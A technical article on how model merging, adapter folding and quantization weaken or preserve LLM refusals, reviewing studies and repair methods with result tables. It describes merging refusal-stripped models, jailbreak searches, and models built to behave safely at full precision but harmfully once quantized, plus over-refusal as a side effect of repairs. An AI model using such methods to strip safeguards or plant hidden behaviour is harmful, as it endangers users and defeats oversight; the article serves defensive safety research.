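Merging deliberately changes weights to give one model the skills of several without more training, whereas quantization and serving software alter a model's numbers as a side effect of saving memory or time. Someone might combine a chat model with a mathematics specialist and a code specialist, and the result takes no more compute to run than any one of them. Safety training also changes the weights, so a merge can weaken it, leave it intact, or let it weaken something else the models learned.

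### Adding task vectors

A *task vector* is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights that fine-tuning started from, $\tau_i=\theta_i-\theta_{\text{base}}$. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, write the common merging methods as one formula:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\sum_i\lambda_i\,f(\tau_i)$$

The coefficient $\lambda_i$ scales each vector, and $f$ is a clean-up step that differs between methods. With no clean-up, the formula is *task arithmetic*. Averaging $N$ models sets every coefficient to $1/N$. Interpolation uses a single vector and a coefficient between 0 and 1, which gives a model partway between the base and the fine-tuned version. SLERP, a variant of interpolation, follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line.

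*TIES-Merging* (2023) added a clean-up step because different vectors often push the same weight in opposite directions. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Set the smallest changes in each task vector to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and keep the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes that have this sign, and ignore the others.
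4. Scale the result and add it to the base.

Another method, DARE, drops changes at random and scales up the rest to compensate. If it drops half, it doubles the others. DARE-TIES does this and then resolves conflicting signs.

Adding weights like this works because the ingredients share a starting point. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that fine-tuning usually moves a pretrained model only a short way and leaves each internal unit in its old role. For a loss $\mathcal L$ whose curvature is at most $L$, they give the bound

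$$\mathcal L(\theta_{\text{avg}})-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal L(\theta_1)+\mathcal L(\theta_2)\big)\le\tfrac{L}{8}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

The closer two models are, the less their average can lose relative to the mean performance of the two. But if one model refuses harmful requests and the other fulfils them, a merge that refuses only half of them still satisfies this bound.

### Folding in an adapter

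Many specialists come as LoRA adapters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is the change. Folding the adapter in means computing

$$W'=W+s\,BA$$

once, where $s$ is a fixed scale, and saving $W'$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and an adapter of rank 16, $A$ and $B$ hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$.

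Merging one adapter into the base model at its intended strength reproduces the fine-tuned model, apart from rounding. For weights near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.00005 is lost. Quantizing after the merge rounds far more coarsely. When a merged model refuses less than the original, the fine-tuning is a more likely cause than the merge. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, trained a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics data that contained nothing harmful. The share of unsafe replies to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, rose from 11.3% to 28.3%.

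Merging several adapters into a model adds interference between them. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) merged four adapters into Llama 3.1 8B one after another, and accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on the GSM8K mathematics problems and from 62.8% to 44.5% on programming tasks. When one of the adapters was defective, the loss on GSM8K was 21.7 points instead of 10.5. Task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.5 kept GSM8K accuracy within one standard error of the unmerged model's. These figures cover only mathematics and programming, so they don't measure the effect of merging on refusals.

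### When one vector is much longer

In a toy model with two weights, both starting at zero, one fine-tune changes the weights by $(3.2,\,-2.4)$, a vector of length 4, and another changes them by $(0.6,\,0.8)$, a vector of length 1. The vectors are at right angles, so overall the two changes do not oppose each other. The table shows the results of merging them by averaging and by TIES (without the trimming step), and how far each merge moves along each vector as a share of that vector's length.

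| Method | Merged change | Along the long vector | Along the short vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (1.9, −0.8) | 50% | 50% |
| TIES | (1.9, −2.4) | 74% | −78% |

Averaging keeps half of each vector's length and leaves the merged model 2.06 away from both specialists. The base was 4 away from the long-vector specialist and only 1 away from the short-vector one, so averaging moves the model closer to the first and farther from the second. TIES is worse for the short vector because the two vectors have opposite signs on the second weight and TIES keeps the longer vector's sign, so the merge moves against the short vector.

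In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a real model. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 1B, one to rate medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness and one to refuse jailbreaks, then merged the copies, weighting them equally.

| Model | Rates harm correctly | Refuses jailbreaks | Answers harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
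| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Rating fine-tune | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal fine-tune | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged model retained refusal but not rating. The two task vectors were almost at right angles (cosine 0.011), but the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the rating vector in every layer, and TIES used the refusal vector's sign in 73.5% of the sign conflicts.

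Choudhary and colleagues describe this as refusal overwriting the recognition of harm, but I think the table only partly supports that. The averaged model refused 81% of jailbreaks and answered 81% of harmless prompts, so it could still tell many jailbreaks from harmless prompts. The original model scored 0.3% on the rating task, far below the 25% or so that guessing would give, presumably because it didn't reply with ratings at all. The merges clearly lost the trained habit of grading harm on a scale.

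The length gap probably came in part from the difference in training set size, about 262,000 examples for refusal and 9,000 for rating. When the researchers retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, the DARE-TIES merge favored rating over refusal, with rating accuracy rising to 20.0% and refusal of jailbreaks falling to 29.2%. Models merged with the other three methods still rated at most 10.5% of prompts correctly. Length therefore matters for some methods, but it doesn't explain the whole collapse. Rescaling the two original vectors to equal length before merging would be a cleaner test, but the researchers leave it to future work.

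### Where the safety training sits

In a 2024 paper subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", Hammoud and colleagues found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the merged model unsafe. Later studies suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which part of the merging formula contains the safety training.

In some merges, $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is a pretrained model without safety training, and the chat model is just one of the ingredients. Its coefficient then scales its safety training along with everything else. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, merged Llama 3 8B Instruct with specialists in this way. The chat model fulfilled 21.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, the mathematics specialist 42.0% and the code specialist 61.3%. Task arithmetic gave 26.5% with the mathematics model and 38.0% with the code model, and TIES gave 35.8% and 45.0%. All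 four merges fall between their parents, as dilution would predict. (A method called Model Stock did better than either parent with the code model, at 17.3%.)

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, merged five adapters for Qwen 3.5, only one of them trained for safety. In the 4-billion-parameter model, simple averaging produced a refusal rate of at most 25.5% on HarmBench, however long the adapters had trained, while TIES reached 68.5%. They suggest that refusal is a localized change, which TIES can preserve but averaging dilutes. Another method they tested adds an adapter only if it improves accuracy on held-out tasks, so it can leave out the safety adapter. The refusal rate with this method peaked at 23.0%.

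The alternative is to start from the chat model and add only the skill. The safety training is then part of $\theta_{\text{base}}$, so no coefficient shrinks it. Ma, Shi and colleagues built 120 merges like this from three chat models, using a harmless mathematics adapter and an "uncensored" model (one with its refusals removed). They counted a reply as harmful only if two judges agreed that it was.

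Merging in the mathematics adapter lowered the share of HarmBench's 400 requests that Qwen2.5 7B fulfilled from 20% to as little as 9%, and the share that Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled from 17% to 7%. The researchers attribute most of this drop to how the judges scored copyright requests, so it suggests that safety was preserved rather than improved. Merging in the uncensored model raised the rates to as much as 61% for Qwen and 54% for Llama. Results from the four merging methods differed by at most 3.5 points, so the method mattered far less than what was merged in. Mistral 7B, which already fulfilled 48% of the requests, fulfilled more after either the adapter or the uncensored model was merged in.

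A harmless purpose is no guarantee, though. An adapter trained on general instructions raised Qwen's rate from 20% to 28%.

### Merges under attack

Ma, Shi and colleagues argue that fixed prompts are a poor test of a merge, because an attacker will keep trying different wordings. They also ran an automated jailbreak search on 50 of the requests. The merges in this table use task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.6.

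| Model | Fixed prompts | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24% | 48% |
| with mathematics | 10% | 28% |
| with uncensored model | 52% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 22% |
| with mathematics | 6% | 12% |
| with uncensored model | 30% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 50% |
| with mathematics | 64% | 54% |
| with uncensored model | 58% | 68% |

Qwen and Llama look about equally safe on fixed prompts, but only Qwen fails under the search. The gap between fixed prompts and attacks is clearest in a Gemma 2 9B merge, which fulfilled 2% of requests on fixed prompts and 60% when the researchers tried a set of public jailbreak templates. The unmerged Gemma had already fulfilled 64% with the templates. Qwen's mathematics merge also did no worse under attack than Qwen itself, although its 28% rate comes from 50 requests and could plausibly be anything from 17% to 42%. The weakness in both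 cases came from the original model. Telling inherited weakness from damage done by the merge requires testing the original under the same attack.

### Interpolating back towards the base

Some people merge a chat model with its own pretrained base to reduce the overconfidence that chat training causes. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) found that this can also improve accuracy. A merged Gemma 3 12B that kept 40% of the weight change from chat training scored 44.3% on a hard knowledge test, with a calibration error of 0.22, while the chat model scored 39.8%, with an error of 0.53.

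The safety cost appears almost immediately. ToxiGen is a test of how models handle hateful language, and higher scores are safer.

| Share of chat training kept | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (chat model) | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 0% (pretrained base) | 43.2 | 60.3 |

Removing a tenth of the change lowered Gemma's score by 28 points on ToxiGen but by only about one point on a test of following instructions. A user who checked only the second score would miss the problem. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, changed little throughout.

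Hu and colleagues argue that a merge can't be less safe than the base, which anyone can download. Their figures slightly contradict this, since most of the Qwen merges score about two points below the base. ToxiGen also doesn't measure refusals, so the sweep can't show whether refusals of harmful requests fall just as abruptly.

Interpolation can make an unsafe domain expert safer. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues mixed the task vectors of domain experts with those of safety-trained models. The merged models were safer than the experts and kept their usefulness, though this is a weaker result than matching the chat model's safety.

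### Safety-aware merging

Three methods try to protect refusals during the merge. They differ in what they need and in which weight changes they alter.

**SafeMERGE** repairs a fine-tuned adapter one layer at a time. It needs the chat model, its pretrained base, and a second adapter trained on safe replies to harmful requests. Djuhera and colleagues trained this safe adapter on between 100 and 2,500 examples, and it works for any number of tasks. For each layer, they subtract the base weights from the chat weights to get $V$, which stands for the safety training. They project the task adapter's change $\Delta W_f$ onto it and measure how much the direction turns:

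$$\rho=\cos\!\big(\Delta W_f,\;C\,\Delta W_f\big),\qquad C=\frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

If $\rho$ is below a threshold, usually 0.65 to 0.75, the method replaces the layer's change with a weighted average of the task and safe adapters. It leaves other layers unchanged. The table compares the results for Llama 3.1 8B with those of two other repairs. RESTA subtracts the task vector of a deliberately unsafe model, and SafeLoRA projects the adapter onto the safety directions without adding a safe adapter.

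| Version | GSM8K accuracy | Unsafe replies on DirectHarm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 73.8% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics | 78.2% | 28.3% |
| RESTA | 74.2% | 11.9% |
| SafeLoRA | 77.9% | 15.1% |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5% | 8.8% |

SafeMERGE kept the whole gain in mathematics and left the model with fewer unsafe replies than it started with. The main results don't include a count of harmless requests refused, so over-refusal could explain some of the drop in unsafe replies.

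**LED-Merging** scores each weight by its size times the gradient of the loss, and keeps a fine-tuning change only if the weight scores highly in both the base and the fine-tuned model. If a weight is selected for two skills, it discards both changes. The scoring requires a small set of example questions and answers for each skill, and enough memory to compute gradients. When Ma, Liu and colleagues used it to merge Llama 3's chat, mathematics and code models, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 20.8%, compared with 32.0% for task arithmetic and 21.5% for the chat model alone.

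The merged model was much worse at mathematics, solving 52.4% of GSM8K, compared with 81.1% for the chat model and 79.0% for the mathematics model. For Mistral 7B, attack success fell from 54.8% in the chat model to 16.0% in the merged model, but the merged model solved 50.3% of GSM8K, the same as the chat model and far below the mathematics model's 75.4%.

**SubSafe-Merge**, from Ma, Shi and colleagues, removes the part of a task vector that lies along a model's safety directions. It needs no training data, only a public copy of the chat model with its refusal direction edited out. The difference between the two models defines the safety directions $\mathcal S$ in each layer, and the merge becomes

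$$\theta_{\text{merge}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\sum_i\lambda_i\,P_{\mathcal S^\perp}\big(f(\tau_i)\big)$$

where $P_{\mathcal S^\perp}$ deletes the component in $\mathcal S$. About 99% of the uncensored model's task vector (measured by squared length) lay in $\mathcal S$, compared with about 0.1% for mathematics or code. Deleting it brought Qwen's attack success rate on fixed prompts from 46% back to 18% and Llama's from 31% to 18%, close to the originals, with no loss in mathematics.

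The projection succeeded partly because the researchers derived $\mathcal S$ from the same kind of edited model that they then merged. For a model uncensored by ordinary fine-tuning, only 0.1% of the task vector lay in $\mathcal S$. Merging it without the projection raised Qwen's attack success rate to 47%, and the projection lowered that only to 45%. The projection didn't help with the general-instruction adapter either. Low overlap with the safety directions therefore doesn't show that a model or adapter is safe to merge, and the merged model still needs its own refusal test.

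## Preserving or repairing safety behavior in quantized models

As with merging, there are ways to protect refusals when quantizing a model. The developer can train the original model to withstand rounding, whoever quantizes it can control the rounding errors, and anyone with both versions can repair the quantized one. Scores for these methods can rarely be compared because the studies measure safety differently. For example, Wee and colleagues and Al Hakim and colleagues both tested Llama 3.1 8B on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The unquantized model scored 62.6% in the first study and 76.5% in the second, which used only the English questions.

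### Training a model to withstand rounding

Ordinary training uses the gradient at the model's current weights. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the fragility measure described earlier, add a short stage that also tests nearby weights. It adds random noise $v$ to the weights $\theta$, subtracts the same noise, and compares the two values of the safety loss $f$:

$$g=\frac{f(\theta+\beta v)-f(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

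Here $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. Repeated steps against $g$ lower the average loss in the neighbourhood of $\theta$, where the rounded weights will probably lie. The full procedure needs only the chat model and a safety dataset:

1. Give the model 100 steps of ordinary safety training.
2. Disturb one layer at a time, with noise and with quantization, and select the layers where the safety loss rises most.
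3. Apply a few of the noise-based steps to those layers.

The first step took 19 minutes and 80 GiB of GPU memory, and the third took two and a half minutes and 26 GiB. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests that Llama 3 8B fulfilled. In the last column, the activations are also rounded to 4 bits.

| Version | 16-bit | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 10.7% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
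| After ordinary safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| After the noise-based steps | 7.0% | 9.0% | 12.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the ordinary safety training. The final drop from 14.7% to 12.3% is only seven requests out of 300, although the drop was larger with a second judge, Llama Guard 3, from 25.0% to 17.7%. The noise-based steps seem to help, because ten of them lowered average attack success more than ten further steps of ordinary training did. Over the whole procedure, average accuracy at 16 bits on 11 general tasks fell from 67.8% to 66.6%.

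Random noise doesn't fully reproduce the effects of rounding, since Kaya traced changes in refusals to the specific pattern of rounding errors. But a model with a wider margin between refusing and complying should withstand both.

### Training in the format that ships

A developer can also avoid the problem by finishing training in the low-bit format it plans to release. OpenAI post-trained its gpt-oss models, from August 2025, with over 90% of the parameters in MXFP4 and evaluated them in the same format. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, has 4-bit integer weights in its largest components, and Moonshot reported its benchmark results at that precision.

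For such models, the tested weights and the shipped weights are the same, so the published refusal scores describe the file that people download, though this doesn't make the models safer. Once someone converts that file to another format, it no longer matches what was tested. Even without conversion, the chat template and inference engine may differ from those used in testing.

This approach differs from the quantization-aware training that earlier studies found to reduce safety. That training starts from a finished chat model and often uses only ordinary text. *Q-resafe* reports that Llama 2 7B originally fulfilled 0.3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. After quantization-aware training on harmless conversations, it fulfilled 16.9% at 4 bits and 15.1% at 8 bits. The similar results at both precisions support the earlier suggestion that the extra training is the main cause. A developer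 who trains in low precision therefore needs to use safety data during that stage or afterwards.

### Adding safety to the quantization objective

Wee and colleagues add the missing safety term in contrastive alignment quantization (CAQ), which rounds both weights and activations to 4 bits. CAQ needs the chat model, its pretrained base and the usual Wikipedia calibration text. It builds on OSTQuant, which rotates and rescales a layer's numbers before rounding them:

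$$WX=(WT)(T^{-1}X)$$

The matrix $T$ has no effect at full precision, but it changes which rounding errors occur. CAQ searches for the $T$ that minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{chat}}^{S_1}\,\|\,p_{Q}^{S_1}\big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}^{S_2}\,\|\,p_{Q}^{S_2}\big)$$

and then rounds with GPTQ. The first term pulls the quantized model's next-token probabilities $p_Q$ towards those of the chat model. It covers only $S_1$, the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely. The second term pushes $p_Q$ away from the base model on $S_2$, the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat and base models. Within each set, the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.75.

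The push can favor a copy that overshoots its original. In the earlier example, where a reply begins with either "I" (a refusal) or "Here" (an answer), suppose the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.8 and the base model gives it 0.3.

| Quantized model's probability of "I" | Pull term | Push term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.34 | −0.23 |
| 0.8 (exact copy) | 0 | 0.58 | −0.44 |
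| 0.9 | 0.04 | 1.03 | −0.73 |

The loss is lowest for a copy that refuses more often than the chat model, not for an exact copy. In practice, $T$ can change only the rounding errors, which limits how much more often the copy refuses.

For Llama 2 7B, the search takes 26 minutes on one A100 GPU, compared with 22 for OSTQuant alone. These are the SafetyBench scores:

| Model | Original | OSTQuant | CAQ |
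|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

The gain for Qwen2 is smaller than the test's standard error of about 0.4 points. The gain for Llama 3.1 depends on $\alpha$. The score was 58.1% with $\alpha$ at 0.5, and the study compared settings on the same test it used for the main results. On 11 general tasks, CAQ scored 0.2 points higher than OSTQuant for Llama 3.1 and 1.1 points lower for Llama 2.

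SafetyBench is multiple-choice and doesn't measure refusals. A test of this kind failed to detect that Kharinaev and colleagues had removed the refusals from a version of Llama. Wee and colleagues also tested Qwen2 with harmful requests from AdvBench, and CAQ again did better than the other quantization methods.

### Keeping critical weights at 16 bits

Al Hakim and colleagues leave the weights that matter most for safety and fairness unrounded. They score each weight by

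$$\text{SafeScore}(\theta)=I_{\text{safe}}(\theta)-\beta\,I_{\text{gen}}(\theta)$$

where $I$ is the average squared gradient of a loss with respect to that weight. The safety loss uses harmful requests from AdvBench, and the general loss uses ordinary instructions. A similar score covers fairness. The method adds the two scores, keeps the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and quantizes the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. It requires 128 examples from each dataset and enough memory to compute gradients, but no retraining.

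Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits gives up most of the saving from 4-bit quantization. The average is $0.6\times16+0.4\times4=11.2$ bits per weight, before counting the record of which weights stay at 16 bits. An ordinary 8-bit copy would be smaller, and in the same study, copies made with LLM.int8(), a standard 8-bit method, stayed within 4 points of their originals on all six safety tests.

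The table shows the share of safe replies to harmful requests in MultiJail, a multilingual test set.

| Model and language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemma 7B, Arabic | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
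| Qwen2.5 7B, Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

The method is meant to preserve the original model's behavior, but in Arabic, Llama's protected copy is 57 points from the original, while the plain AWQ copy is 7 points away. The protected copy may be safer, but not because the method preserved the original's behavior. Gibberish is an unlikely explanation, because the judge could mark nonsensical replies as invalid. The copy may have become more likely to refuse any request in Korean or Arabic, which the test can't rule out because it included only harmful requests. The protected copies did about as well as the originals on AlpacaEval, but that test of general helpfulness is in English.

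Al Hakim and colleagues also compared their scoring rule directly with the one from *Q-resafe*, which multiplies each weight by its gradient. When each rule protected 20% of Llama's weights, the attack success rate on the HEx-PHI test set was 6.7% with their rule and 9.3% with *Q-resafe*'s. On Do-Not-Answer, a larger set, *Q-resafe*'s rule did better, with 3.4% against 4.8%. Neither rule is clearly better for safety, though Al Hakim and colleagues' rule did better on fairness.

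### Repairing fine-tuning damage during quantization

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, address a different problem. They start from a model that has already lost refusals through fine-tuning, and use quantization as an opportunity to restore them. SafeMERGE repairs the same kind of damage by merging. Q-realign works in two steps:

1. Take the chat model from before the fine-tuning and record its activations on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. For each layer, fit a linear *probe*, a simple classifier that separates the two groups. This takes about ten minutes on a CPU.
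2. Quantize the fine-tuned model layer by layer, using 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Adjust the scaling and clipping of the numbers so that harmless prompts keep their activations and harmful ones move further to the harmful side of the probe's boundary.

If the probe has weights $\mathbf w$ and offset $b$, and $\hat h$ is the quantized activation, the loss for a harmful prompt is

$$\lambda\log\!\big(1+e^{-(\mathbf w^\top\hat h+b)}\big)$$

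This loss shrinks as the activation moves deeper into the harmful side, where the original chat model would refuse. For harmless prompts, the loss is the usual squared error in the layer's output.

Most of the tests used 8-bit weights and activations. The models in the table had been fine-tuned on a set of general instructions in which the researchers had replaced a tenth of the examples with harmful ones. The harmful rate is the share of AdvBench requests that got a harmful reply, and accuracy is the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

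| Model | Harmful rate before | Harmful rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.2% | 8.7% | 48.3% | 47.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% | 4.0% | 68.8% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4% | 5.8% | 74.3% | 72.8% |

For a 7-billion-parameter model, the repair takes about 40 minutes on a consumer RTX 4090 and needs 7 GB of GPU memory. The repair is less effective at lower precision. With 4-bit weights, Llama's harmful rate was 13.6%. With 4-bit activations as well, it fell to 2.9%, but accuracy fell to 28.4%, close to guessing. Tan and colleagues rightly dismiss that low harmful rate as meaningless because the replies had become incoherent.

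### Patching a finished copy

Q-resafe starts from a copy that someone has already quantized and trains it to imitate its original. It needs both versions and a set of prompts, which can be harmless:

1. Collect a reply to each prompt from both versions. Treat the original's reply $y_w$ as the better one and the copy's reply $y_l$ as the worse one.
2. Select the weights that matter most for the replies, by default the top 60%, and repeat the selection from time to time.
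3. Train a low-rank change to those weights, round it to the copy's format and add it in.

For a prompt $x$, the training minimizes the standard preference loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_Q(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_Q(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{Q_0}$ is the copy before patching and $\pi_Q$ the copy during it. The loss falls when the original's reply becomes more likely and the copy's own reply less likely.

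*Q-resafe* tests this on 4-bit copies of Llama 2 7B. The least safe copy, made with a method that combines quantization and fine-tuning (QLoRA), fulfilled 42.3% of AdvBench's harmful requests. The table shows the results of updating different shares of the weights with the patch. MT-Bench scores general conversation from 1 to 10.

| Share of weights updated | Attack success | GPU-hours | MT-Bench |
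|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 0 | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

Preference training repairs the model's safety behavior, and selecting which weights to update mainly saves time. Updating every weight gave the best safety and the best conversation score, which is evidence that a patch need not leave most weights unchanged to protect the model's abilities.

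For AWQ copies, the researchers skipped the training and kept the critical weights at 16 bits instead. They sampled 49 replies to each request under different settings and counted only the most harmful one. Across six sampling setups, plain 4-bit AWQ raised the success rate of attacks on Llama by 4 to 17 points, while the protected copy stayed within 1.3 points of the original. Here the method preserved the original's behavior, unlike in Al Hakim and colleagues' Arabic test. With the default 60% of weights protected, however, the file would again average about 11 bits per weight.

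### Behavior that appears only after quantization

Someone can build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized. Safety tests of the 16-bit file would miss this, and quantizing that file again would reproduce the bad behavior.

Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, propose a defense that doesn't require knowing what the bad behavior is or whether there is any. The person quantizing the model needs only the full-precision file, the quantized copy and 50 harmless prompts:

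1. Let the quantized model generate up to 16 tokens for each prompt.
2. At each layer, feed the same input $x$ to the full-precision weights $W_F$ and the quantized weights $W_Q$, and record the difference between their outputs, $(W_F-W_Q)x$. Using the same input keeps out errors from earlier layers.
3. Find the directions in which these differences are largest, and collect them as the columns of a matrix $B$.
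4. Restore the full-precision output in those directions only:

$$y=W_Qx+BB^\top(W_F-W_Q)x$$

The correction splits into two thin matrices, like a LoRA adapter, but needs no training. Restoring 32 directions per layer raised the average model size from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB, while restoring all the observed directions raised it to 4.90 GiB.

An alternative, QVec, treats the change that quantization makes to the weights as a vector and counteracts it. Kaya found that mirroring the rounding errors reversed the shift in refusals, which suggests why this could work. Another defense, QuantGuard, uses gradients to decide whether to round individual weights up or down.

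Seo and colleagues compared the defenses on four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using one 8-bit and two 4-bit formats. The planted behaviors were inserting a brand name, refusing harmless requests and fulfilling harmful ones. The table's second and third columns cover versions of Qwen2.5-3B built in three related ways to fulfil harmful requests. The last column gives the average success of planted behaviors across several models built by a quite different method.

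| Version | Fulfils harmful requests | MMLU | Planted behavior, different method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0–15% | 64.4% | 0.0% |
| Quantized, no defense | 82–88% | 60.7% | 68.2% |
| QVec | 0–4% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard | 0–4% | 61.1% | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 0–5% | 62.4% | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, all directions | 0–4% | 63.7% | 0.3% |

All the defenses in the table worked against the related constructions, though QVec lowered the MMLU score by 5.5 points. Only ReQOR also worked against the different method. Its hardest case was a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B built to refuse harmless requests, which still refused 11.3% of them even after ReQOR restored all directions.

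ReQOR assumes that the full-precision model behaves well, so it can't help if that model is already unsafe. It also relies on the planted change showing up on harmless text. Seo and colleagues didn't test models whose makers had tried to hide the change from this defense.

### Over-refusal and other side effects

A repair meant to restore refusals may also make the model refuse harmless requests, as ordinary safety training did in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. Most of the repair studies wouldn't detect this, because they measure usefulness with knowledge questions and everyday instructions, which rarely sound dangerous.

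Q-resafe has some protection against refusing harmless prompts, because its preferred replies include the original model's helpful answers to such prompts. Q-realign has less, because its probes learn to separate everyday instructions from plainly harmful requests. They might classify a harmless question about killing a computer process as harmful and cause a refusal.

Repairing a quantized model can increase over-refusal. Seo and colleagues applied L²QER, a general method for correcting quantization errors, to a version of Qwen2.5-3B built to refuse harmless requests after quantization. L²QER raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 33.6% to 49.6%, even though the model's MMLU score improved on average across the tests.

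A repair can also alter other safety behavior while barely changing the overall score. CAQ brought Llama 2 7B within 0.3 points of the original model's overall score on SafetyBench, but the quantized model scored 4.6 points lower than the original on ethics questions and 10.4 points higher on recognising offensive language.

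## Testing a converted copy against its original

Neither bit width nor perplexity shows whether a copy still refuses what its original refused, and a repaired copy can overshoot. The reliable check is to send both versions the same prompts and compare the replies in pairs. The following procedure is close to the one Kaya used:

1. Run the original and the copy in the same engine, with the same chat template and sampling settings.
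2. Confirm that both receive identical token ids.
3. Send both the same harmful, borderline and harmless prompts.
4. Let the replies finish, and have a judge label the full text.
5. For each set of prompts, count the labels that changed in each direction.
6. Repeat the test with an 8-bit copy, to see how much changes when almost nothing should.

### Holding everything else equal

The original has to run in the same engine as the copy. To test llama.cpp's Q4_K_M files, Kaya first made 16-bit GGUF files from the same weights and used those as the baseline. Sharing an engine doesn't rule out every software fault, because engines use separate code for low-bit weights. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the original Llama 3.3 70B and a 4-bit copy in vLLM. The original scored 57.2% on a group of benchmarks and the copy scored 17.7%. A spot check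 in the transformers library showed a much smaller loss, so they suspected a bug in vLLM. After a drop that large, a tester should try a second engine before attributing the loss to the weights.

Llama's template inserts the current date, so the prompt can change even when nobody edits the template. Kaya fixed the date to keep runs on different days comparable. Kaya also sent token ids instead of text to llama.cpp and checked that the server had processed the same number of tokens. A matching count rules out an added start token but not a substituted one, so comparing the ids is safer where the engine reports them.

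These controls isolate the effect of the weights, but they also hide any fault in the template that ships with the copy. Testing what users will get requires a second run with that template and the engine's default settings.

Greedy decoding gives one repeatable reply per prompt, but most users sample. Kaya forced each reply to begin with a compliant opening and sampled the rest. Two runs of the same original disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. The original and the 4-bit copy disagreed only slightly more often, on 18.1% and 19.4%. A sampled test therefore needs several replies per prompt, as Prasad and Pal also recommend for high temperatures.

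Harmless and borderline prompts reveal changes that don't appear with harmful ones. Kaya's 4-bit Qwen3-4B refused harmless requests written like jailbreaks less often than the original did, by 8.6 percentage points. The MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B added an invented user turn to 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts. The judge also needs a label for incoherent text, so that it isn't counted as a refusal or an answer.

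### An invented example

Suppose a tester sends 400 harmful prompts to an original and its 4-bit copy and gets these invented results.

| | Copy fulfils | Copy does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fulfils | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Original does not | 30 | 310 | 340 |
| Total | 78 | 322 | 400 |

The attack success rate rises from 15.0% to 19.5%, a shift of $(30-12)/400=4.5$ points. Churn is $(30+12)/400=10.5\%$.

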